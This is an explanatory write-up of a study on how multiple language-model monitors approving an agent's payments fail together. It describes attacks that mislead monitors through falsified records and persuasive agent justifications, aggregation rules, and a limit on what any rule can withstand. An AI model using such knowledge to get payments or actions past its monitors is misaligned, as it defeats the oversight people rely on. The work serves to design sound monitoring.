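When several monitors check one action, someone has to decide how many must approve it. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this on an agent that proposes payments. Three records could confirm a payment: the invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's website. Four small open models each checked the payment against each record separately, which made 12 monitors that each saw only one record.

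The study included many deliberate attempts to make the monitors err. When monitors reliably approved a fraudulent payment, all of them had read the same falsified record. Their mistaken blocks of correct payments, however, were spread across all three records and depended mostly on which model was checking.

One falsified record can mislead all four monitors that read it, so a simple vote is safe only if it requires at least five approvals. But in the worst cases, eight to ten monitors wrongly blocked a correct payment, leaving only two to four to approve it, so a five-approval vote would block it too. Requiring approvals based on two different records solves both problems, because four approvals based on the same falsified record are not enough, and a correct payment can pass with only two approvals if they are based on different records.

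Zanolini fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data for the main test. These are the results for correct payments, many of them under attack:

| Rule for approving a payment | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Best weighted vote | 7.4% |
| Best vote with a fixed number of approvals | 33% |
| Majority | 57% |

The source rule and the best weighted vote each approved about 0.1% of the frauds, so the source rule was no less safe. With the margin of error, the difference of 6.5 points could be between 3.3 and 9.8 points.

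Like PACT, the rule groups outputs by the observation behind them, but this test has a clearer practical result because it measured wrong decisions in both directions. The test also supports withholding the agent's explanations from monitors. When Zanolini hid the agent's written justification from a copy of the monitors, the rate of wrongful blocks fell to within five percentage points of the rate without an attack.

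The source rule did fail a stricter test. Let *M* be the set of all monitors, *A* any set that one attack can lead to approve a bad payment, and *R* any set that one attack can lead to block a good one. A rule that always decides correctly can exist only if

*A* ∪ *R* ≠ *M*

for every such pair. If *A* and *R* together contain every monitor, then the monitors still approving a good payment all belong to *A*. The same monitors could approve a fraud, and no rule could tell the two situations apart from their approvals.

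No rule for combining the 12 language-model monitors in Zanolini's study can withstand every attack in it. In one attack, ten monitors blocked correct payments, and both of the monitors that approved them read the invoice. A falsified invoice could have produced the same two approvals for a fraudulent payment. Zanolini had predicted that this would not happen and reports it as a negative result.

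Adding a thirteenth monitor solved the problem for the attacks in the study. This monitor is an ordinary program that compares the payment's details with the company's record. Persuasive text doesn't affect its result, although a false record still can. With the program included, the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote blocked 5.8%.

Zanolini concedes that for payments like these, three such programs running on three structured records would make the language models unnecessary. The models are useful for evidence without fixed fields, such as an email or a code change.

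Stronger models also narrow the gap between the source rule and the better votes. In a later test that Zanolini had not planned in advance, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra almost never made a mistake unless their own record was false. With these models, neither the source rule nor the better votes made any errors on the test cases. Requiring all three sources to approve still performed badly, blocking 31% of correct payments. Counting sources therefore helps most when monitors outnumber sources and some monitors are unreliable.

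The rule is harder to apply to a coding agent. Auto mode's two checks use the same text, so they count as one source. The repository's status is closer to a second source, because the software obtains it directly. Tests might be a third if the agent didn't write them. For the many commands with no independent record, the choice is between trusting one source and asking a person. As a next experiment, Zanolini suggests using tests and a specification to decide whether to approve code changes.

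### What a comparison with learned fusion would need

The best voting rule in Zanolini's study was partly learned. It weighted each monitor by its accuracy on training data, as the Chair–Varshney rule does, and so treated the monitors' errors as independent. The study did not include a jointly trained model, which could learn that four monitors reading the same record tend to fail together and might also learn the source rule by itself.

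To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would give the same verdicts and scores to three systems: the source rule, a model trained on all the verdicts and scores with each monitor's source labeled, and the same model with a cap on how much each source can add. They would tune all three to approve the same share of frauds and then compare how many correct payments each blocks. They should hold back whole types of attack from training, since a model that has seen every type would look better in the test than in use. They should also vary the amount of training data, because the source rule needs none and a trained model would probably improve with more.

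Researchers would need about 1,850 correct payments per system to distinguish one that blocks 0.9% of them from one that blocks 2%. They would need about 3,000 frauds, with none approved, to show with 95% confidence that a system approves fewer than 0.1% of frauds. Payments under the same attack tend to go wrong together, so the number of different attacks matters at least as much as the number of payments. Zanolini's main test had 84 combinations of attack and target, a small number to divide between training and testing.

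Training would not overcome the worst-case result for a model that sees only which monitors approved. A model that also read the three records might distinguish cases that look identical from the approvals alone. But it would be a language-model monitor that reads every source, so a single falsified record or misleading text could affect its whole decision. The comparison should therefore include such a model as a fourth system, with attacks designed specifically against it.
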